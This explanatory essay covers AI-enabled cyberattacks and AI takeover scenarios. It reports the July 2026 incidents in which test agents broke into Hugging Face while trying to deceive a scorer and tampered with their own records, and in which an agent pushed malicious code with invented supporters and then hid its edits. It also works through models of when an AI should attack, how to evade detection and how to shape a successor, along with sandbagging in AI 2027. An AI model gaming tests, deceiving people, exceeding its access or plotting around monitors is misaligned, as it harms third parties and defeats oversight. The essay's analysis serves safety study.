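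These prices cover only the model's computing. An attacker would also need a way into the network, equipment that investigators can't trace, and a model without working safeguards. People can remove safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for much of 2025. A full-length run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress on The Last Ones, so its low price would be of little use in an attack that needs steps it can't complete.

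Attackers also need less skill than before. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave AI agents a set of hacking challenges that people had attempted with the help of 2025 chatbots. The human participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. In one case, an agent saved time by building on what a different AI model had already done to the target. If defenders clean up incompletely after a failed attack, the next attempt may start closer to the goal.

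Criminals had begun to use such tools by the autumn of 2026. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays an NCSC warning that autonomous hacking tools had broken into organizations and disrupted their work since September. The attackers exploited old, simple weaknesses, but the tools could find in minutes one that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

### A race to find and fix weaknesses

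Faster searching gives defenders less time to make repairs. Suppose attackers take a days on average to find a particular weakness, with the same chance of finding it each day, and the defender takes t days to fix it. The chance that the attackers find it before the repair is

1 − e^(−t/a).

If a is 30 days, a defender who makes repairs within a week loses the race about 21% of the time. If AI cuts a to one day, the same defender loses more than 99.9% of the time. To get back to 21%, the defender would have to make repairs in less than six hours. The numbers are invented, but they show why the NCSC now advises organizations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

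AI also helps defenders find vulnerabilities. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's Logan Graham as saying that companies with early access to Mythos Preview had found many thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. Anthropic had an interest in reporting good results for its own model, and Graham was counting discoveries rather than repairs. In a smaller, two-week project, AISI staff used AI models to examine a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

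On the two simulated networks with flags, Claude Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to strengthen its defenses and alias2-mini took 3 to 5, while an unopposed attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 protected all 30 computers for $1.31, so cheap computing helps defenders too. But a real organization has to check that a fix won't stop its payroll or hospital equipment, and some old systems can't be fixed at all. SecurityBrief reports that a test by Simbian, which sells AI for security work, found current models far short of what a defender working alone would need.

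Discovering a vulnerability is easier to automate than getting approval to restart a server, and Lohn lists bureaucracy among the attacker's advantages. Automation may therefore speed up attackers more than defenders in organizations where people must approve every change. Letting software isolate a suspicious computer without human approval, as Maersk did after NotPetya, narrows this gap but sacrifices some reliability.

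Cheap attempts are most valuable to a criminal who will accept any victim, because he can try a thousand companies to find a badly defended one. An AI trying to seize power would need to break into particular networks, such as the one its developer uses to monitor it. If that network were well defended, breaking into hundreds of other companies would not help, unless one of them supplied software to it, as the makers of M.E.Doc did to Maersk.

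## AI agents that attacked live systems in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking two security tests acted outside their test environments and attacked real organizations and people, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AISI's agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Unlike the defenders in the cyber ranges, the people they attacked had no head start and did not know that an attack had begun.

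### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but on the evening of 8 July one of them started a message board that others could find. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

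OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July and says that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face counts from 9 July, when the agents were still preparing. It recorded about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to have been connected with security tests. Even so, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organization.

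Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI staff investigated after an alert about agents in the company's own systems. They found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, compared findings with Hugging Face, and concluded on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI told the public the following day.

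METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, they had found a general way to produce the answers the test required. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it and broke into Hugging Face for clues. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

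OpenAI attributes a simpler motive to the agents, saying they were looking for the solutions online. METR's account is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But its investigators had only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI systems that were often unreliable to read most of the material, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every destructive command the attackers sent to the company's cloud services was a simulation.

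### Hundreds of agents sharing their results

Most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents still got through several stages, each of which depended on the one before, by sharing what they found. Without that sharing, such a long chain of steps would seem unlikely to succeed.

Suppose a break-in has n steps, each agent has a chance p of completing any one step, and m agents try. If they work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes every step is

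1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

If each success immediately lets all the others start from the next step, the chance becomes

[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]ⁿ.

With five steps, a 10% chance of success at each and 50 agents, the first formula gives 0.05% and the second gives 97%. A long chain protects defenders well against 50 agents working separately, but hardly at all if the agents share their results. These figures assume that the agents' chances are independent and that sharing has no drawbacks.

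The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared results quickly. One obtained the first confidential data from the company's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the result was on the message board 26 minutes later. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack. METR looked at 533 agents active on the board in this period and found that over 90% soon took part. Nobody had planned the whole attack in advance. As in Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, the attackers only had to find a useful next step and survive if it failed.

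As a group, the agents could recover from many failures because losing one agent did not end the attack. Some agents persuaded others that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Several of these recruits crashed or ended their own runs but left useful information behind.

Sharing also spread mistakes. Hundreds of agents worked from the false belief about the scorer, which METR traces to their reading of the research paper that introduced the test. Adding more agents could not correct an error they all shared. METR says that by 13 July the agents had still not found the general way past the scorer that they wanted, although OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives," which is true of the break-in.

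METR also can't tell how much the cooperation helped. The agents developed rules for assigning work and stopping one another's experiments, but they sometimes got into conflicts, and some of their joint projects may have been distractions.

### Minutes for the agents and days for the people

The times OpenAI reported and METR's date for the end of the attack show how much faster the agents acted than the people.

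| Time after the agents first took data | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Other agents could read the result on the message board |
| 11.5 hours | An agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| About 2 days | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| About 8 days | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| About 9 days | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because the agents knew about their own discovery at once and the defenders first had to notice it. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack for more than a week, but the delay after noticing was only about half a day. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents were still gaining access to its systems almost five hours later, and in the first hours of 20 July staff removed the accounts the agents had created.

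OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June its security software raised an alert about agents taking the same test. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the weakness by early on 6 July, but agents found a way around the repair within 47 hours. OpenAI had fixed a symptom, like the Ukrainian companies that cleaned up the malware of May 2017 without finding its source. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand how important the communication between agents was. The research model behind most of the later attack had also trained while an earlier message board was in use, and the repair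 did not change what it had learned.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's concession that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The team had the relevant facts on 27 June, within about a day of the agents first taking control of the service, but let the test continue. Correcting the problem sooner would therefore have required better judgment as well as faster alarms.

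The agents surprised both companies, but they do not seem to have planned to. METR found that they tried to alter the records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer, but it saw no sign that they meant to fool people. There is also no evidence that they deliberately chose a weekend for the attack. They went unnoticed for so long mainly because nobody expected agents in a test to attack another company.

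OpenAI controlled the computers running the agents and could easily have ended the attack at any time by shutting down the test, but it did not know the attack was happening. Something similar to a shutdown happened by accident early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped, and it thinks the lack of useful results also contributed to the decline. The attack was already weaker by the time Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

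Hugging Face had to fight the attack without that control. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company discovered the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts. The company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but they would not process real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. OpenAI had switched off comparable safeguards for the test. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, and its AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. AI tools therefore helped the defenders recover some of the lost time, but only after they had found a model that would process the attack data.

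### The maintainer who rejected the code

AISI's incident happened two weeks later, between 25 and 28 July, while it was comparing two cyber ranges of the kind it uses to score models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took none in 44 runs. The 19 actions were closely connected, and most came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are poor evidence of how often such behavior would occur elsewhere.

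In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, recognized the problem and refused. The agent then edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. AISI said it had never before seen unprompted deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

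The refusal kept the code out of a program that other people used, before anyone had connected the proposal with AISI. One person could stop this plan because that person controlled the one point it had to pass through. By contrast, a LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes an agent that recognized the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal did not stop the attack, because hundreds of other agents could do the same work.

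The maintainer stopped only one attempt. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of such proposals (an invented figure) and an agent sends them to 50 projects. If the decisions are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one project accepts the code. AISI's agents could work in volume. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that in another run Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories and 33 software releases. One agent also left public messages inviting others to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

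Nobody at AISI had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. AISI first noticed a problem on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Here too most of the delay came before the alert, but unlike OpenAI's team in June, AISI's staff stopped everything as soon as they understood what they were seeing.

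AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In one case, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. According to Chaos Labs, the agent briefly gained control there and looked for login details but found none.

### Attacks without a plan for power

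These cases are better evidence about speed and repetition than about a fight for control. The agents were trying to pass tests. They did not need to keep control of Hugging Face's servers, govern anyone or survive after the test ended, so they avoided the later steps that a takeover would require. They also had little reason to hide from people. An AI seeking power might attack more carefully, which could make it harder to detect but would also slow it down and leave it fewer attempts.

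Difficult or broken tasks seem to have encouraged both attacks. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. Agents with solvable tasks and normal safeguards may behave much better. OpenAI says attacks on its test infrastructure can become more than 100 times rarer when a model runs with the instructions and software that customers use, but it calls the experiments behind this figure preliminary.

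The targets were unprepared, which makes the agents look stronger than they might against an alert defender. Like lists of military surprises, the record leaves out attempts that failed quietly or succeeded without causing an alarm. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, and the total can't be used to calculate how often an agent's attack succeeds, but it suggests that the two July cases are a small and unusual sample. One of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

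### Faster alarms and faster attacks

The organizations changed their procedures. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July and restricted network access for its tests. It also expanded its use of software that monitors agents' actions and the reasoning they write down as they work. The software should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have made more difference on 27 June than a faster alarm, because the team would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

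OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI tested its software on an attack it had already studied. Two consecutive half-hour limits would also be slow for an attack in progress, since the agents averaged about 160 actions an hour according to Hugging Face's records.

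Hugging Face now aims to call a responder within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and its staff must now justify giving agents internet access.

Incidents reported up to December 2026 do not show that detection became faster overall. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions an OpenAI agent's intrusion, made public in September, into an Australian healthcare database, and says that all the documented cases lacked monitoring and controls. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents reportedly getting into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than half a day. In IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, security consultant David Kennedy says that agents stole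 a client's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and that the client did not notice for about four and a half hours. Nobody has independently verified his account. Four and a half hours is much less than two days, but Kennedy says the staff noticed only because their systems had stopped working.

The attackers may have become faster in the meantime. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* cites a case Microsoft described in November, in which an AI agent went from searching public code for passwords to extracting protected data in five minutes. The article warns that this is a single case and mentions a campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed. Such reports favor dramatic attacks and rarely include detection times, so they can't establish a trend. But a security team that meets a 30-minute target would be too late to stop a five-minute theft.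 The article therefore recommends controls that automatically refuse unauthorized requests, before anyone has identified an attack. These controls would work even if the defenders' correction interval were much longer than the attacker's, as long as the attacker couldn't bypass them.

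## Scenarios of an AI takeover and the number of tries

An AI trying to take over the world would have to gain control and then keep it against people who could still cut off its electricity, which the agents that attacked live systems in July 2026 did not have to do. Nobody has seen an AI attempt this, so the evidence consists of written scenarios and arguments about them. Much of the disagreement is over how many failures each side could survive.

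### Killing everyone

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer describes their method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

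They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them, which is too few to hit everyone directly or to make all the world's farmland radioactive. Some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed, and they could rebuild the population.

Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. If a second pathogen were just as deadly and killed independently of the first, only about 80 people would survive both. However, islanders who escaped the first because no ship came would probably escape the second for the same reason. Vermeer says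 the AI's main obstacle would be communities like these, which would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, since people could move toward the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, which is less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year. An AI would have to get factories to produce these gases without international monitors noticing.

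The team also identified four things an AI would need on any of these routes. It would need the goal of causing extinction and control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep working after society collapsed, because it would still need to find survivors. An AI that lacked any of these would fail, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps by accident.

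These findings support the argument that disorder protects defenders, at least against extinction. An extinction attempt, like a nuclear first strike, fails if a small remnant survives, and people are already scattered, though nobody planned this as a defense.

A takeover may require much less than killing everyone. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's study found that AI was unlikely at the time to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause great destruction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would take control first and could then take its time killing people. Governments have carried out genocides with simple technology once they controlled a population. On this view, a village that survived the first attack would not have defeated the AI, because the AI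 could return to attack it a century later.

That is a good answer to the RAND team's point about survivors, but it depends on the AI keeping control. The Observatory expects that humanity would probably never regain control after losing it. An AI that could correct its mistakes within minutes might well be a stable ruler, but it would still be like the holder in Alfaro and colleagues' game, who has to keep the system in place forever while the expeller has to succeed only once.

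### The last chapter of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, tells the story of a takeover month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next. The writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people at most tasks, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

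By September 2027 OpenBrain's Agent-4 has goals that differ from the company's. OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, as long as it seems trustworthy, so instead of trying to escape, it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. The company's researchers find signs of this and want to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

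In *AI 2027*, the AIs have captured the political institutions by 2030, and public trust grows with every week that passes without treachery. Consensus-1, the AI that now controls the world, spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels, then decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, and once almost everyone is infected, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest.

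Sensitive dependence would do little to stop this final attack. Nobody could predict who would infect whom, but Consensus-1 needs to predict only the average rate of spread. It also has a dozen weapons in case some fail, and drones to attack anyone the weapons miss. The attack could go wrong if a hospital recognized the infection before the spray, but Consensus-1 already runs the factories by then. Its predecessors took the greatest risks in the autumn of 2027, when one more piece of evidence or a more cautious executive might have led OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

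### Filters, sensors and partial failure

Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the 2030 attack would be far from certain to work. He finds the scenario inconsistent because it includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet in 2030 people apparently have no better protection from disease than they do now. He reasons that if the world's strongest AI can cover the fields with factories, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

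He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling infected people at once, so that they stay home, could cut it by another factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. If R₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody has protection, the number with all three measures is

R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18.

For a disease with an R₀ of 15, about as contagious as measles, R is 0.83, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

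A weapon that spreads quietly threatens the second measure. If tests can't detect the infection, the factor of 3 disappears, R rises to 2.5 and the outbreak grows. Buterin proposes equipment that reads the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment and reports any unfamiliar ones, even if no one feels ill. He admits that his defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), but he doubts that either could deliver the sudden, clean victory in the story.

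Buterin doesn't claim that people would win a biological war cleanly either. His more modest claim is that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position. A short calculation shows when this would work. Let π be the chance that the attack succeeds, and let w be the value of the AI's present position as a share of what complete victory would be worth. If a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing, attacking pays only if

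π > w.

An AI that can expect 90% of what it wants without fighting should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. Consensus-1 already has nearly everything, so it should be fairly easy to deter, unless it thinks people might take its position away. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has a w close to zero and might attack even at very poor odds.

Buterin says his defenses would work only under three conditions. Local authorities, rather than puppets of Consensus-1, must run physical security. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack every country's defenses at once. It also must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

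He is optimistic about hacking in the long run, because developers with bug-finding AI could remove flaws before releasing their software. But his evidence that bug rates are falling comes from a survey by an AI research tool, which is thin support for such a large claim. An eventual advantage for defenders also wouldn't help if the attack came before they had repaired their systems. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If providing these took too long, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers.

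### Who builds the defenses

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. In the discussion among researchers there, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, objected that a superintelligence would probably choose a better way to kill people than any plan we can come up with. We therefore learn little about the danger by showing that one method might fail.

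This objection is hard to test because it applies to any proposed defense. Chaos limits the objection somewhat, since no amount of intelligence would make a method work if it depended on a long forecast of a chaotic system. But an AI with many methods could pick one that needed no such forecast, as good pinball players keep the ball on ramps they know. Buterin's defenses would still remove some of the easier options.

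Demski's other objection weakens Buterin's case more. In *AI 2027*, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and they would design the filters and sensors. They could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version.

The researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch them. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already neglect measures that outsiders recommend, and few people conclude from this that the companies are evil. A handful of suspicious employees would have the same trouble convincing their colleagues. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, answered that such a program would have a substantial effect on the AIs if everyone at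 OpenBrain supported it. Kokotajlo accepted this but had imagined that the company's leaders trusted their AI. Davidson's test could help, but only if the people in charge were suspicious enough to run it and act on the result.

Kokotajlo also conceded that he expects real events to be messier than the scenario, because history is usually messy and the story had to be short. He could imagine a messy war in place of a single biological strike. He still thinks people would probably lose, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. Even if every attempt to hack France's power grid failed, France would still face an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

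That is a reasonable judgment about 2030 in the story, when the AIs control industry in both countries. A messy war in 2027 would be different, because Agent-4 has no army then and runs on computers in a data center that people can still turn off.

### Humanity's first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that humanity gets only one critical try, which comes the first time an AI could take over if it tried. If human precautions fail then, the failure cannot be repaired. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but after an AI takeover there might be no engineers left, or none with the power to act on what they had learned.

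Testing beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tests have to take place while the AI cannot take over. A cashier who steals only when the cameras are off will pass every check made with the cameras on. A power-seeking AI has a similar reason to behave well until it has a real opportunity to take over, and it may be able to tell such an opportunity from a test.

Many critics accept that there will be a first critical try but deny that people must go into it ignorant. Researchers can study weaker AIs, find out which ones scheme, and test whether changes in training stop the scheming. If the AI is not working against its overseers when it becomes able to take over, that moment need not be especially dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that such lessons will be reliable, because he expects too many conditions to change between the tests and the first critical try.

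Suppose a company has six precautions, each with a two-thirds chance of still working against a much more capable AI. If the company needs all six to work, its chance of staying safe is 9%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 99.9%. In this case the humans have the long plan, and redundancy helps them as it would help an attacker. But both figures assume that the precautions fail independently. If all six are monitors that send their alerts through the same server, an AI that controls the server defeats them all.

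### Weaker AIs that fail first

Other critics argue that the AI is the side that must not fail. Before any AI can reliably defeat humanity, there will be weaker ones, and some of these may attack too early. A failed attack is a "warning shot" that alerts people to the danger and gives them a chance to respond.

The first AI to attack will probably be one that overestimates its chances. Suppose each AI that wants power has a 2% chance of being confident enough to attack far too soon. If 100 such AIs judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks far too soon is 87%. But if all 100 are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same judgment, and the chance may be closer to 2%.

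A warning also helps only if people act on it. Suppose companies build four generations of AI, each of which would like to take over. An attack has a 1% chance of success for the first generation, 10% for the second, 50% for the third and 95% for the fourth. After each failed attack, people may permanently stop developing more capable AI. The table gives the chance that some generation takes over.

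| Chance that each failure ends development | All four generations attack | Only the last two attack | Only the last attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 50% | 22% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 77% | 93% | 95% |

If the earliest AIs attack and people always respond, humanity is almost safe. If people respond to only one failure in ten, the early attacks help much less. If the first three generations do not attack, people get no warning, so their willingness to respond makes no difference.

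Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond well. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, or invest heavily in defenses in advance. In *AI 2027*, a warning fails in a similar way. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4, the public is furious, and the government sets up a committee. In the race ending, the committee still lets OpenBrain continue.

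People sometimes heed warnings. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 helped turn several countries against nuclear power. OpenAI stopped running the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although that attack killed nobody and had nothing to do with seizing power. A deadly takeover attempt would probably cause a stronger reaction. A laughably bad attempt might instead convince people that AI was harmless, and later AIs could study why the attempt failed.

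### Waiting for better odds

A capable AI might avoid giving any warning by waiting. Agent-4 does this when it stays in its data center and earns OpenBrain's trust. But while it waits, its developer may replace it or discover what it wants. Let P(t) be the chance that an attack after t months would succeed, and let h be the monthly chance that people stop the AI before it acts. The overall chance of success is

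(1 − h)ᵗ × P(t).

Suppose an attack today has an 80% chance of failure, and that chance halves every six months as the AI grows stronger. If people have a 1% chance of stopping the AI each month, it should wait about 20 months. The attack would then have a 92% chance of success, or 75% counting the chance that people stop the AI first. If the monthly chance of being stopped is 5%, the AI should attack after only about 8 months, when the attack has a 68% chance of success, and its overall chance falls to 45%. Even fairly weak monitoring would therefore push the AI to attack earlier, when it is more likely to fail.

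The decision to wait also depends on an estimate of P(t), which chaos makes less reliable. The AI can rehearse parts of an attack, such as breaking into a copy of a network, but it can't practice taking over the world. If it plans to attack as soon as its estimate passes 90%, it will tend to attack when the estimate is too high. The Chinese spies in *AI 2027* face the same problem of timing. They think they may be able to steal OpenBrain's model only once, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one that the company may guard more closely.

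However, an AI could use the time to reduce its uncertainty. It might read the emails of the people who could shut it down to find out how they would do it. That would reveal hidden information, but it would not let the AI forecast a chaotic system much further ahead. The AI could also wait until it no longer needed a long forecast. By 2030, Consensus-1 has captured the institutions that run elections, so it does not have to predict them years in advance. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for an AI that must guess its odds of success while people still hold most of the power, but a much smaller one for an AI that has already gained power by other means.

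People can be too easily reassured while the AI waits. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that an AI is scheming, and that a scheming AI would have a 1% chance of giving itself away each week. A year without detecting any scheming should lower their estimate only to about 13%. If a scheming AI would never give itself away, that year should not change their estimate at all.

### Many plans at once

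A powerful AI might also pursue many plans at once. It could try to influence several governments while looking for flaws in a hundred computer networks, and shift its effort to whatever was working. Human conspirators find this difficult because they have to agree on a plan and remember who is doing what. The first dangerous AIs might also find it difficult if they are weaker at planning than at other tasks.

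Running more plans gives the AI more chances of success but also more chances of discovery. Suppose each plan has a chance s of success and a chance d of detection, and otherwise fails quietly. If the detection of one plan exposes them all, the chance that at least one of k plans succeeds and people detect none is

(1 − d)ᵏ − (1 − d − s)ᵏ.

If each plan has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, an AI that tries one plan succeeds about 10% of the time. Trying ten plans raises its chance to about 40%, the highest it can reach. With 100 plans, its chance falls below 1%, because people almost always detect at least one.

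The AI would do much better if detection of one plan exposed only that plan. For example, it could use separate human helpers who did not know about one another or about the AI. Parallel plans also help less if they share a weakness. If every plan requires the AI to keep running in one company's data center, a single decision by that company can end them all.

### Power that people hand over

An AI could avoid many of these risks by gaining power legally. It could run companies well, advise ministers, and become so useful that people kept giving it more responsibility. It could recover from most failures along the way. For example, losing a contract would not alarm anyone, and the AI could bid for another.

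Chaos weakens this approach less than it weakens a secret plan with fixed steps. The AI would not need to know which company or minister would matter in five years. Like Cortés, it could take whatever opportunities came up, provided it survived its setbacks. If Barak and Edelman are right that extra intelligence helps least with long-term strategy, the AI would still progress more slowly, since its forecast of the next election might be little better than an ordinary one. But it could gain influence whichever party won.

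The main difficulty with the slow approach would be time, because a model may serve for only a year or two before its developer replaces it, and its successor may not share its goals. Agent-4 deals with this by secretly shaping Agent-5, which *AI 2027* describes as a difficult technical problem. People could also take back power they had legally given the AI, as long as it did not control the courts, police and ministries that would have to act. The slow approach may therefore contain its own critical try, the last point at which people can still reverse their decision, and they might not notice when they had passed it.

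### Detection and shutdown

The argument from warning shots assumes people would recognize a failed attack as the work of an AI and find out which one. OpenAI took about nine days to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even though the agents had discussed their plans openly. If Agent-4 had quietly sabotaged a safety experiment, the researchers might have thought the experiment had simply failed.

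Those who expect the AI to hide until it can win must assume that it makes no revealing mistakes for months or years, under constantly changing tests. *AI 2027* does not assume this. Agent-3, the older AI that OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them do better on some safety research. Noise should make a system worse at its work, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing the work badly and that the noise interfered with this. Deception can take precision, so noise may hurt a deceiver more than an honest worker. People could use noise in this way without predicting anything the AI would do.

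The people who detect an attack must also be able to stop it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency." The participants stressed that, before the crisis, people would have to prepare rapid ways to analyze AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan. A government that began writing its plan during the attack would lose much of the benefit of noticing it early.

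A shutdown also works only if people can reach every copy of the AI, and one hidden copy could survive, as Maersk's directory did in Lagos. In the story, however, OpenBrain's leaders could turn Agent-4 off in the autumn of 2027 but choose not to, because they don't want to lose their lead over China.

### Allies and rivals among the AIs

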